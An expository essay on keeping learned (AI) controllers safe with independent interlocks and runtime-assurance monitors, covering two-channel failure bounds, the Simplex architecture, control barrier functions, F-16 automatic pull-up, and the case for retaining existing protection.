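Probabilities for the channels can be multiplied safely if one of the channels is simple enough. This method came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim they were fault-free, so it only had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary system was hardwired and did much less, and it was simple enough that it might contain no design faults.

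*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) expresses this difference as a formula for a system with a complex channel, A, and a simple one, B. B is perfect if it will never fail to act when it should, however many demands it meets. p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B is the probability that B is *not* perfect.

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

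P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

We can multiply the probabilities here because B's imperfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. B either has a dangerous design fault or doesn't, and its design was the same before this demand arrived. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore doesn't change the probability that A will get this particular demand wrong, so the covariance is zero. The calculation relies on a very pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B always fails when A does.

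The bound is also why the second channel has to be simple. A large neural network almost certainly mishandles some input, so its p_B is close to one and the bound is hardly better than p_A alone. A second network may still reduce accidents, but this argument does not show that it would.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them can be connected. If channel A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood the plant, the assessor should also worry about channel B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of some common cause that defeats both channels:

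P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the lowest figure that UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. With 10⁻³ for p_A and a cautious 10⁻² for p_B, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

They consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for suitable software. The evidence would include a precise specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. If a test in the final assessment reveals a failure, engineers can no longer claim the channel is perfect and have to replace all of it.

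### An AI controller with an interlock

The same reasoning applies to a learned controller that keeps a chemical vessel below its pressure limit, with an independent interlock behind it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a disturbance occurs ten times a year that will cause dangerous pressure unless the controller responds correctly. The controller gets one in 100 wrong, so the interlock is needed once every ten years on average. The interlock has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous design fault and a one in 500 chance that its hardware has broken when it is needed.

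| How an accident can happen | Calculation | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI errs and the interlock's design is faulty | 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| AI errs and the interlock's hardware has failed | 10 × 0.01 × 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| A common cause defeats both | 10 × 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0004, or one in 2,500 years |

Without the interlock, there would be an accident every ten years on average. For the AI alone to reach one accident in 2,500 years, it could mishandle no more than one disturbance in 25,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 75,000 simulated disturbances without an error, repeated after every retraining. With the interlock, the test would need only 300 disturbances.

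Making the AI ten times better would cut the total only threefold, to 0.00013, because the common-cause term would stay the same. Past a certain point, the owner would do better to give the interlock its own pressure sensor than to keep training the controller.

The figure for design faults is the hardest to defend. Leveson thinks that engineers should not assign probabilities to software flaws at all. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they could not yet do so for any problem. Littlewood and Rushby admitted that nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they had little idea what values to expect in practice.

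These are serious objections to quoting the total as if it were a measurement, but they matter less to the decision to fit the interlock. If the probability of a design fault were ten times higher, at one in 100, the accident rate would be 0.0013 per year, or one accident in about 770 years. That is still 77 times lower than the rate with the AI alone, even assuming that a faulty interlock never helps.

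### What the bound takes for granted

A perfect safeguard does what safety requires. A proof can show only that its program matches the specification, which may differ from what safety requires. At the Westinghouse plants where emergency injection started only if both pressure and pressuriser level were low, a proof would have shown that the start-up logic matched its specification, but the pumps could still have stayed off in a leak like the one at Three Mile Island.

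The interlock also needs a sensor that detects the hazard. If the interlock shares a faulty gauge with the AI, the situation belongs under C, which is then far above 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby left out hardware failures for simplicity, so these need their own term, as in the table.

Finally, nothing should be able to cancel the interlock's output before it reaches the equipment. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between its tanks, and whichever one the system rated healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults that day, and the one rated healthier calculated the right commands but could not transmit them to the pumps. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft, and the crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam.

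A separate, simpler device monitored the fuel levels and could warn when they were low. The aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false warnings, since the fuel computers had more sensor data. The investigators recommended letting the simple device always trigger the warning. An engineer who lets an AI controller suppress "nuisance" trips because the controller has more data about the plant would be repeating the A340 arrangement.

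### False trips

False trips also cause losses, and they can happen at any time, whereas the interlock is useful only in the rare hours when there is a demand. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the total risk by adding the losses from false trips to those from accidents.

With the earlier figures of $100,000 for a needless shutdown and $100 million for an explosion, the interlock in the example reduces the expected cost of explosions from $10 million a year to $40,000. It is well worth fitting even if it trips falsely once a year. But if a false trip did as much harm as the accident, the interlock would be worth fitting only if false trips happened less than about once in ten years, which is how often the AI would otherwise cause an accident. Automatic functions on aircraft, such as MCAS, have this problem.

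A simple design also helps with false trips. An interlock with no design faults that cause false trips will never trip because of its design, so the expected rate of false trips from design faults is the rate for an imperfect interlock multiplied by the probability that the interlock is imperfect. Evidence of perfection has to cover both missed demands and false trips, because a device that trips constantly never misses a demand.

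### Nearly perfect is enough

Even if an interlock passes every test, engineers may have no more reason to believe it is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. A long run of successes is almost as likely from a device that fails once in a billion demands as from a perfect one. If the assessor makes only weak assumptions before testing, then in the worst case even an endless run of successes does not raise the probability that the device is perfect.

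Their answer is to ask for less. They call a channel *quasi-perfect* if it fails on no more than a tiny fraction ε of demands, so that it will probably never fail in service. For example, a reactor that places two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years will produce 100 demands in total. With an ε of 10⁻⁴, there is a 99% chance that the system meets all of them. If p_B is now the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

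P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

Setting ε to zero gives the original bound. The new first term is not multiplied by p_A, because B's few failures might all fall on demands that A also gets wrong. So the bound is useful only if ε is very small.

In one of their illustrations, an assessor starts with a 10% chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect, with ε set at one in a million. That chance falls to about 5% after 1,000 tests without a failure, to 2.5% after 100,000, and to about one in a million after ten million. They based these inputs loosely on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of the 27 programs never failed.

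Another example shows how much the remaining doubt matters. The assessor is 95% confident that A fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that the chance of B not being quasi-perfect is at most 1%. With an ε of 10⁻⁷, the assessor can then be 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in five million. But if the assessor can set no limits for the cases where these claims are wrong, the average failure probability could be as high as 5%, because both claims might be badly wrong at once. If the assessor is also certain that A fails on at most one demand in 1,000 and that the chance of B not being quasi-perfect is at most 10%, the average falls to about five in a million. For an interlock behind an AI, a modest but certain limit on the worst case may therefore be worth more than a stronger claim held with 95% confidence.

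### When the AI creates more demands

These bounds are probabilities per demand, and Littlewood and Rushby multiply them by the demand rate to get accidents per year. A controller that runs the vessel closer to its limit, as in the first pressure-vessel example, creates more demands and so raises the accident rate in proportion. If small upsets that used to be harmless become dangerous, the AI in the table might face 100 disturbances a year instead of ten. The accident rate would then rise from one in 2,500 years to one in 250, even though the AI still handles 99% of disturbances correctly.

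This change is easy to miss because the interlock's certificate and the controller's test score both stay the same. It is also hard to see in the number of trips. The interlock now faces an average of one demand a year instead of one every ten years, but there is still a 37% chance of none in the first year. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate of one a year with 95% confidence would take three years without a demand. Disturbances are more frequent than trips, so counting them would reveal the change within months.

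Multiplying the demand rate by the chance that the interlock is broken overstates the accident rate when demands are frequent. Suppose the interlock's hardware develops a hidden fault once in 250 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. A fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the chance that the interlock is broken at any given moment is 0.5/250, or 0.002, as shown in the table. With one demand in ten years, hardware failures lead to 0.0002 accidents per year. With one demand a year, the formula gives 0.002, though a more careful calculation gives about 0.0015. With 1,000 demands a year, the formula gives two accidents per year, which is impossible because the hardware breaks only once in 250 years on average and somebody would repair it after the first accident.

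Under IEC 61508, if a safeguard faces more than one demand per year, engineers use its rate of dangerous failures per hour, which for this interlock is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Frequent demands also weaken the evidence from past successes. Zhao and colleagues count a demand as the whole excursion from safe operation to shutdown, not as one cycle of the control loop. They assume long periods of safe operation between demands, which makes it reasonable to treat each demand as independent of the last. A learned controller that triggers its interlock every few minutes presents it with almost the same situation each time. A thousand successful interventions in one week are then little evidence of how the interlock would handle a different kind of demand.

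## Keeping a learned controller inside a safe region

A learned controller that triggers its interlock every few minutes is expensive to run and hard to assess. Such frequent trips happen partly because a fixed limit depends on the value of one measurement and not on how fast it is changing. A trip set at 10 bar acts at 10 bar whether the pressure is rising slowly or quickly. Engineers have to set the limit low enough for the fastest rise they expect, so the plant also stops during slower rises that it could have handled without stopping.

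*Runtime assurance* avoids some of these stops. While the system runs, a separate checker tests the unverified controller's commands or the system's state, and intervenes before recovery becomes impossible. The checker lets the controller run close to a limit when the system is changing slowly, but intervenes much earlier when the system is changing fast.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994. Its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. It has three parts:

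- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, now often a neural network, which runs the system most of the time;
- a safe controller, which is simple enough to analyse and may do little more than slow the system down and stop it;
- a monitor, which switches command of the equipment between the two controllers.

The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still recover if it took over now, not how well the neural network is working. Engineers can determine whether recovery is possible from a model of the equipment and the safe controller, without understanding the neural network.

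The *safe region* is the set of states from which the safe controller can still avoid harm. It is smaller than the set of states in which no harm has occurred yet. For example, a car heading for a wall too fast to stop is undamaged but has already left the safe region.

### Where to draw the switching line

Suppose that a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and that the safe controller can only brake, at 6 m/s². The braking distance is v²/2a, or 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 metres first, so it needs 37.3 metres in total. The safe region is therefore every combination of distance d and speed v for which

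d > v²/12 + 0.2v

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 2 m | 10.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 4 m | 37.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 75 m | 6 m | 81 m |

An interlock that always brakes 37.3 metres from an obstacle would be right only at 20 m/s. At 10 m/s it would stop the car 27 metres short of the obstacle, and at 30 m/s the car would still be doing about 23 m/s when it hit.

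The monitor also has to switch before the car reaches the edge of the safe region. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². A car doing 20 m/s that passes the check at 37.4 metres could be 35.4 metres away and doing 20.3 m/s by the next one, when it would need 38.4 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch while even the learned controller's worst possible command would leave the car inside the safe region at the next check, which at 20 m/s means switching at 40.4 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, the monitor has to switch at 41.4 metres.

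A monitor that reads the proposed command can intervene a little later, because it does not have to allow for the worst possible command. If the learned controller is only holding the car's speed steady, the car can safely continue until it is 39.3 metres away.

Few systems have a safe region that fits in one line of algebra. Nesti and colleagues used a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright, whose state consists of two angles and two speeds. They could not calculate its safe region exactly, so they fitted an ellipsoid inside it:

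xᵀPx < 1

Here x is the list of four state variables and P is a matrix the researchers found by optimisation. The left-hand side is zero when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and reaches one at the edge of the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, the monitor may switch too early but never too late. To check that the ellipsoid lies inside the region, the researchers simulated the safe controller from many points on the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the controller recovered every time.

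A less cautious method divides the possible states into small cells and calculates, for each cell, whether the safe controller would recover from anywhere inside it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this for a wheeled robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the safe controller. Because they did it in advance, the check on the moving robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.2, well within the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle.

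### Correcting a command

Simplex takes control away from the learned controller completely, which can be abrupt. A *control barrier function* instead lets a filter make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. The designer defines a safety margin, h, that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero. With α at 0.5 per second, a margin of 40 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres per second, and a margin of 10 metres by at most five. If the learned controller's command breaks this rule, the filter calculates the nearest command that satisfies it.

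For the car, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/12 (leaving out the 0.2-second delay to keep the algebra short). The rule then becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ 6 × (α × h/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, α is 0.5 and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The acceleration the filter permits depends on the distance.

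| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.3 m | 60 m | 3 m/s² | The car accelerates at 2 m/s², as commanded |
| 73.3 m | 40 m | 0 | The car holds its speed |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | −3 m/s² | The car brakes at half strength |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | The car brakes fully |

A car with this filter would start slowing early and never reach the last row at 20 m/s. The Simplex monitor would let it accelerate for longer and then brake hard. Setting the filter's α to 2 instead of 0.5 would let the car hold 20 m/s until it was 43.3 metres away.

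Finding a valid margin is easy for a car on a straight road, but Jäger and colleagues describe it as an open problem for nonlinear systems whose actuators have limited strength. For example, a margin based only on the distance to the obstacle would not account for how hard the car can brake. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle. This can be quick if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, but otherwise it is hard to guarantee that the calculation will finish in time.

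A *shield* enforces a logical rule instead of a numerical margin. It blocks any action that would break the rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a tank must never hold more than 10 units of liquid, its inlet adds one unit per second, and the inlet valve takes three seconds to close. Opening the valve at level 8 wouldn't break the rule immediately, but the level would reach 11 before the valve could close, so the shield blocks the command. The shield allows the same command at level 7 because the valve could close by the time the level reached 10.

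The designer can work this out in advance by listing every combination of level and valve position and marking those from which a violation is unavoidable. During operation, the shield only has to look up the current combination. An inhibit, such as one that blocks control-rod withdrawal above a set power, is a shield that does not look ahead. Listing every combination suits equipment with a modest number of states, because the list grows very quickly as components are added. Twenty valves that are either open or closed have more than a million combinations.

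### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Runtime assurance has a substantial operational record on the F-16 fighter, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. In a tight turn, acceleration can drain blood from a pilot's brain and make the pilot pass out. Pilots also become disoriented, or concentrate on a target for too long, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s this way between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

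The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. It does the car's calculation in three dimensions and pulls up instead of braking. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes how the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

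The system waits until the pull-up is almost too late because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose. If it took over whenever the ground was near, it would spoil their attacks, and they would probably turn it off. The programme's manager told Air Force Magazine that it acted "at the very last possible second" when it saved its first pilot, who was making a steep strafing attack.

Another pilot, a student, blacked out at about 17,000 feet. Fighter Sweep reports that the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and that a fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. Pilots often stay unconscious longer. In Taiwan in December 2025, an F-16 without the system dropped from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke its pilot in time to save him.

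Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is slightly older. Both organisations helped develop the system, and counting a "save" requires judging what would otherwise have happened, but that judgement is fairly reliable when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but a fair test of that claim would count the equipped aircraft that crashed anyway as well as the saves.

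The tallies also leave out *nuisance activations*, pull-ups that the pilot did not need. An unexpected pull-up could ruin an attack or surprise a pilot flying in formation. Fighter Sweep interviewed a number of current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system, which suggests that nuisance activations are rare, but the sample was informal and does not provide a rate per thousand flying hours. According to Defence Blog, pilots can override the system, so a needless pull-up does not leave them without control.

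Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### AI flying an F-16

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. In 2023, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI, but DARPA, the US defence research agency, said they did not have to during the dogfights. If the experimental software exceeds set flight limits, automatic safety trips also disconnect it and return the aircraft to its normal flight controls and the safety pilot. The arrangement resembles Simplex, with a trained person as part of the backup.

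More recently, the X-62A used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 training jet, as Ryan (2026) reported in August in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The AI therefore also had to sense the other aircraft correctly. A month earlier, D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, described flight tests of another modified F-16, with a human on the loop. That aircraft belongs to a separate DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements.

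These flights are good evidence that a learned controller can fly a fast jet through demanding manoeuvres with independent limits around it. They are weaker evidence about the limits themselves, because if the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI, the flights did not test how well disengaging it during a dogfight would have worked.

### A fallback controller on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex more directly, by making the learned controller fail. They divided one computer chip into two isolated parts with a hypervisor, a program that lets separate operating systems share hardware. The neural network ran in one part. The other part held the monitor and the safe controller, and only it could access the motors, so every command from the network passed through it. The monitor also switched to the safe controller if the network's output was late.

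On the pendulum, the control cycle was 4 milliseconds and the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling over. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, which left only 0.02 milliseconds to spare.

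Strictly, the monitor should test the pendulum's predicted next state, because a single bad command might carry the pendulum out of the true safe region before the next check. The researchers left out this test to save computing time. They relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true safe region, and never saw a failure caused by the omission.

The second test used a small rover that drove along a corridor with a laser scanner. The safe controller capped its speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was fairly near and at 1 m/s when it was nearer. It stopped the rover when the obstacle was closer still, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. The researchers then simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's maximum speed to 2 m/s. The rover weaved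 more than usual and the speed caps took effect several times, but it reached the end of the corridor without a collision or a safety stop.

The mechanism worked in both tests on real hardware against deliberate faults, and most proposals lack such evidence. The published runs are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The two halves also share one chip, so a power fault could stop both. Three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

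### Overcautious limits

The researchers made the rover's side limits smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and more cautious limits would have stopped the rover constantly. This problem is common because the safe region has to allow for the worst case, so the monitor often intervenes when nothing is wrong.

In Perception Simplex, an older design for cars, a neural network drives while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and simple geometry. The layer is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the detection method. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the layer would be certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall within 40 metres. With the brakes in the earlier example, the car could then safely drive at up to about 20.7 m/s. But the layer has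 no information about lanes, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the road.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane detection. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores all others. The researchers compared the designs in a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each scenario. In every run, they made the network miss a stationary obstacle.

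| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the obstacle in the car's own lane, both safety layers stopped the car, so it never finished the route. In a separate simulator, the safety layer could also send the obstacle's position to the driving software, which could then change lanes before braking became necessary. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

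The safety claim relies on a proof, because ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 26%. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, the sensors work and the lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection has to work anyway, since a car that cannot find its lane is dangerous with or without a safety layer. They allow the safety layer to use a learned output only if that output is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither feeds into the other.

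This independence is weaker than it sounds. In Bansal and colleagues' test, both outputs came from the same neural network and the same sensors, so one fault could corrupt both. If both fail, their formula gives Synergistic Simplex a higher accident risk than the older design, Perception Simplex. For example, if a lane fault causes an accident with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time, the accident probability is 0.2 with Perception Simplex, 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.92 with the network alone. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, which would be fair only if a lane fault rarely misled the safety layer.

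### Inaccurate models

A proof about the safe region applies to the model of the equipment, and the real equipment may respond differently. If rain halves braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 70.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the monitor still switches at 40.4 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 13.5 m/s.

Jäger and colleagues measured this gap with their wheeled robot, which had to stay within one metre of a path, as it would on a pavement. They gave it two safe controllers. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually recovered faster. The monitor predicted where each command from the main controller would take the robot and allowed the command only if at least one safe controller could recover from there. To test this setup, the researchers injected faults into the main controller. In the simulations, these faults reversed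 its steering.

In a simple simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control step ahead was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. Later tests used a more realistic simulation, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and finally the physical robot.

| Steps predicted | Time ahead | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, physical robot |
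|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which adds a safety margin. Ten steps looked sufficient in simulations of a circular path with one safe controller at a time, but on the physical robot only 15 kept it within a metre in every set-up. All the violations at ten steps happened when the robot had both safe controllers available and the monitor switched directly to the faster one. The second controller had let the main controller stray further before the monitor switched, but it also used up some of the margin.

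The researchers then let a neural network drive the robot round an urban test track, with 12 prediction steps. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres and needed about one brief intervention per run. This is encouraging, but they found the extra steps by trial and error, and the proof does not cover them. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model so that a future proof could cover the extra steps.

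### Wrong perception

Even if the monitor calculates the safe region correctly, it fails if it has the wrong position or speed. If the car's distance sensor reads ten metres too high, a monitor set to switch at 40.4 metres will switch at 30.4, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. At Tempe, a monitor that relied on Uber's object tracks would have placed the pedestrian outside the car's path until about 1.5 seconds before impact.

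It therefore helps to give the monitor its own sensors. Nesti and colleagues did not use the rover's camera for the monitor because distances estimated from images are less reliable, but the neural network steered by the same laser measurements that the monitor used. A fault in the scanner could have given wrong measurements to both. The researchers recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

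The F-16 has a similar weakness. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared at night after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft lacked the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), and the loss led to calls to install it sooner. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from the same mission computer, so if that computer had failed, the system could not have acted either.

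Large language and vision models add another source of error when they describe the surroundings to the rest of the system. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex-style layer beneath such models, but warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the description. They want each component to report "unknown" instead of a guess when its output is uncertain. A monitor could then treat the unknown area as an obstacle. The paper is a research agenda with no test results, and the approach depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty.

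### Repeated switching

If the monitor gives control back as soon as the system re-enters the safe region, a faulty controller may immediately push the system out again. The two controllers then alternate rapidly, which wears out motors and valves and can make the system unstable even if it would be stable under either controller alone. Jäger and colleagues note that control barrier functions can have the same problem, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region turn the correction on and off.

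The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. On the pendulum, the safe controller took over when xᵀPx reached 1 and kept control until the value fell below 0.1. Jäger and colleagues tried three thresholds for returning control and found no consistent difference between them on their robot, so the gap doesn't always need careful tuning.

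A gap slows the alternation, but a permanently faulty controller can keep regaining control unless the stop latches, as the rover's did. A reasonable compromise might be to return control to it automatically a few times, then leave the safe controller in charge until an engineer has looked at the fault.

### No recoverable state

These guarantees all assume that the system starts inside the safe region and that no event outside the model pushes it out. If a crate falls off a lorry 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, no switching rule can prevent the collision.

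A designer can reduce this risk by making the car slow down wherever something could appear suddenly. For example, if a pedestrian might step out from behind a van five metres ahead, the car must approach at no more than about 6.6 m/s. Applying this rule to every parked vehicle would make the car very slow, so designers have to accept some situations it cannot recover from.

They also have to decide what the software does in those situations, when there may be no available command that satisfies a control barrier filter's rule. Passing the learned controller's command through unchanged would remove the filter's protection when it is most needed. Full braking is a better default for the car. It would still hit the crate, but at 14.4 m/s instead of 20 m/s, with about half the energy. Uber's test car in Tempe did not have this default.

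## The case for adding AI to existing protection instead of replacing it

A default such as full braking helps only if the owner leaves it in place, and an owner whose AI controller has run well for years has reasons to remove it. Protection equipment needs regular testing and sometimes shuts down the plant unnecessarily, and the AI may handle ordinary disturbances better than anything else on site. The argument for keeping the protection anyway has five premises.

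1. Some failures would do so much harm that people would not accept them even if they were very rare.
2. Nobody can yet show that the AI is reliable enough to prevent those failures by itself.
3. Engineers can show that the existing protection is as reliable as its role requires.
4. The protection costs little as long as the AI behaves well.
5. Adding the AI does not weaken the protection.

If all five are true, the owner should install the AI and keep the existing protection. All five could be true even of a controller that outperformed every operator in the industry, because the argument depends on what people can demonstrate about the controller, not on how good it is.

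### What could defeat each premise

The premise about harm is easy to defend for a power reactor, but it is false for plenty of other equipment. If a learned controller waters a greenhouse, the worst likely result is a lost crop, so the owner might reasonably let it replace the previous system. Cars are a harder case because Americans tolerate roughly 40,000 road deaths a year, so in practice a driverless car is "intolerable" if it does worse than human drivers.

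The evidence needed to show that an AI is reliable depends on the standard it has to meet. No learned controller has run a reactor for close to the millions of failure-free hours that a strict standard requires. Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers, who crash often enough that a large fleet can collect the needed evidence within a few years.

Mathematical proof could also defeat this premise. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved safety properties of small neural networks built for an experimental drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Such methods might work for a controller that reads a handful of gauges, but they are much further from working for one that uses camera images, because nobody can define in numbers which images contain a pedestrian.

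Engineers can test a trip with thousands of simulated demands, but the results cover only the hazards the trip's designers thought of. Suppose a learned controller saves energy by opening and closing a valve hundreds of times a day. The pressure never reaches the limit and the pressure trip passes every test, but after two years the pipe cracks from fatigue. Because AI can create hazards that the existing trips don't cover, engineers have to repeat the hazard analysis when they add it.

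Removing a trip would avoid the cost of needless shutdowns, but the owner would first need evidence that the AI is safe enough without it. At the earlier figures of $100,000 for a needless shutdown and $100 million for an explosion, removing a trip that causes one needless shutdown a year would save money only if the AI alone would cause an explosion less than once in 1,000 years. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3,000 plant-years without a dangerous failure. A company with 100 identical plants would need 30 years, and could not change the AI during that time.

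The owner's staff can most easily make the last premise false. They might let the AI and the trip share a gauge, give the AI permission to reset the trip, or let the AI run the plant so close to its limits that demands on the trip become frequent. The one-way data link at PUR-1 is good evidence that the AI there cannot interfere with the reactor's own controls. Each site needs similar evidence about its own wiring and the number of demands on its trip.

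### False trips and cautious limits

Critics can fairly object that this argument compares a hypothetical accident with real losses. A cautious limit reduces output every hour of the year, and a false trip can cause harm as well as financial loss.

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London. Two large generators cut out, and so did many small ones whose protection misidentified the disturbance as a disconnection from the grid. The frequency fell so far that other automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to protect the rest of the network, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). Some trains were stranded for hours. Without that protection, the small generators would have done less harm that day.

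But the protection is needed because a generator that keeps feeding a disconnected section of the grid can electrocute a repair crew. Britain's network companies kept it and paid owners to change its settings so that this kind of disturbance would not set it off. Adjusting protection is usually a better answer to false trips than removing it. Runtime assurance deals with cautious limits in much the same way. Developers can also help by rewarding the AI for staying away from the limits as well as for output.

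The objection holds where stopping wrongly does as much harm as the hazard. Keeping the protection then carries a serious risk of its own, so the argument supports only a limited form of it, such as the redesigned MCAS, which acts once and which a pilot can overpower.

### Perrow and Sagan on extra layers

The sociologist Charles Perrow (1984) argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning a fault spreads before anyone can interrupt it. Extra safety devices add parts and connections, so they can create new kinds of accident.

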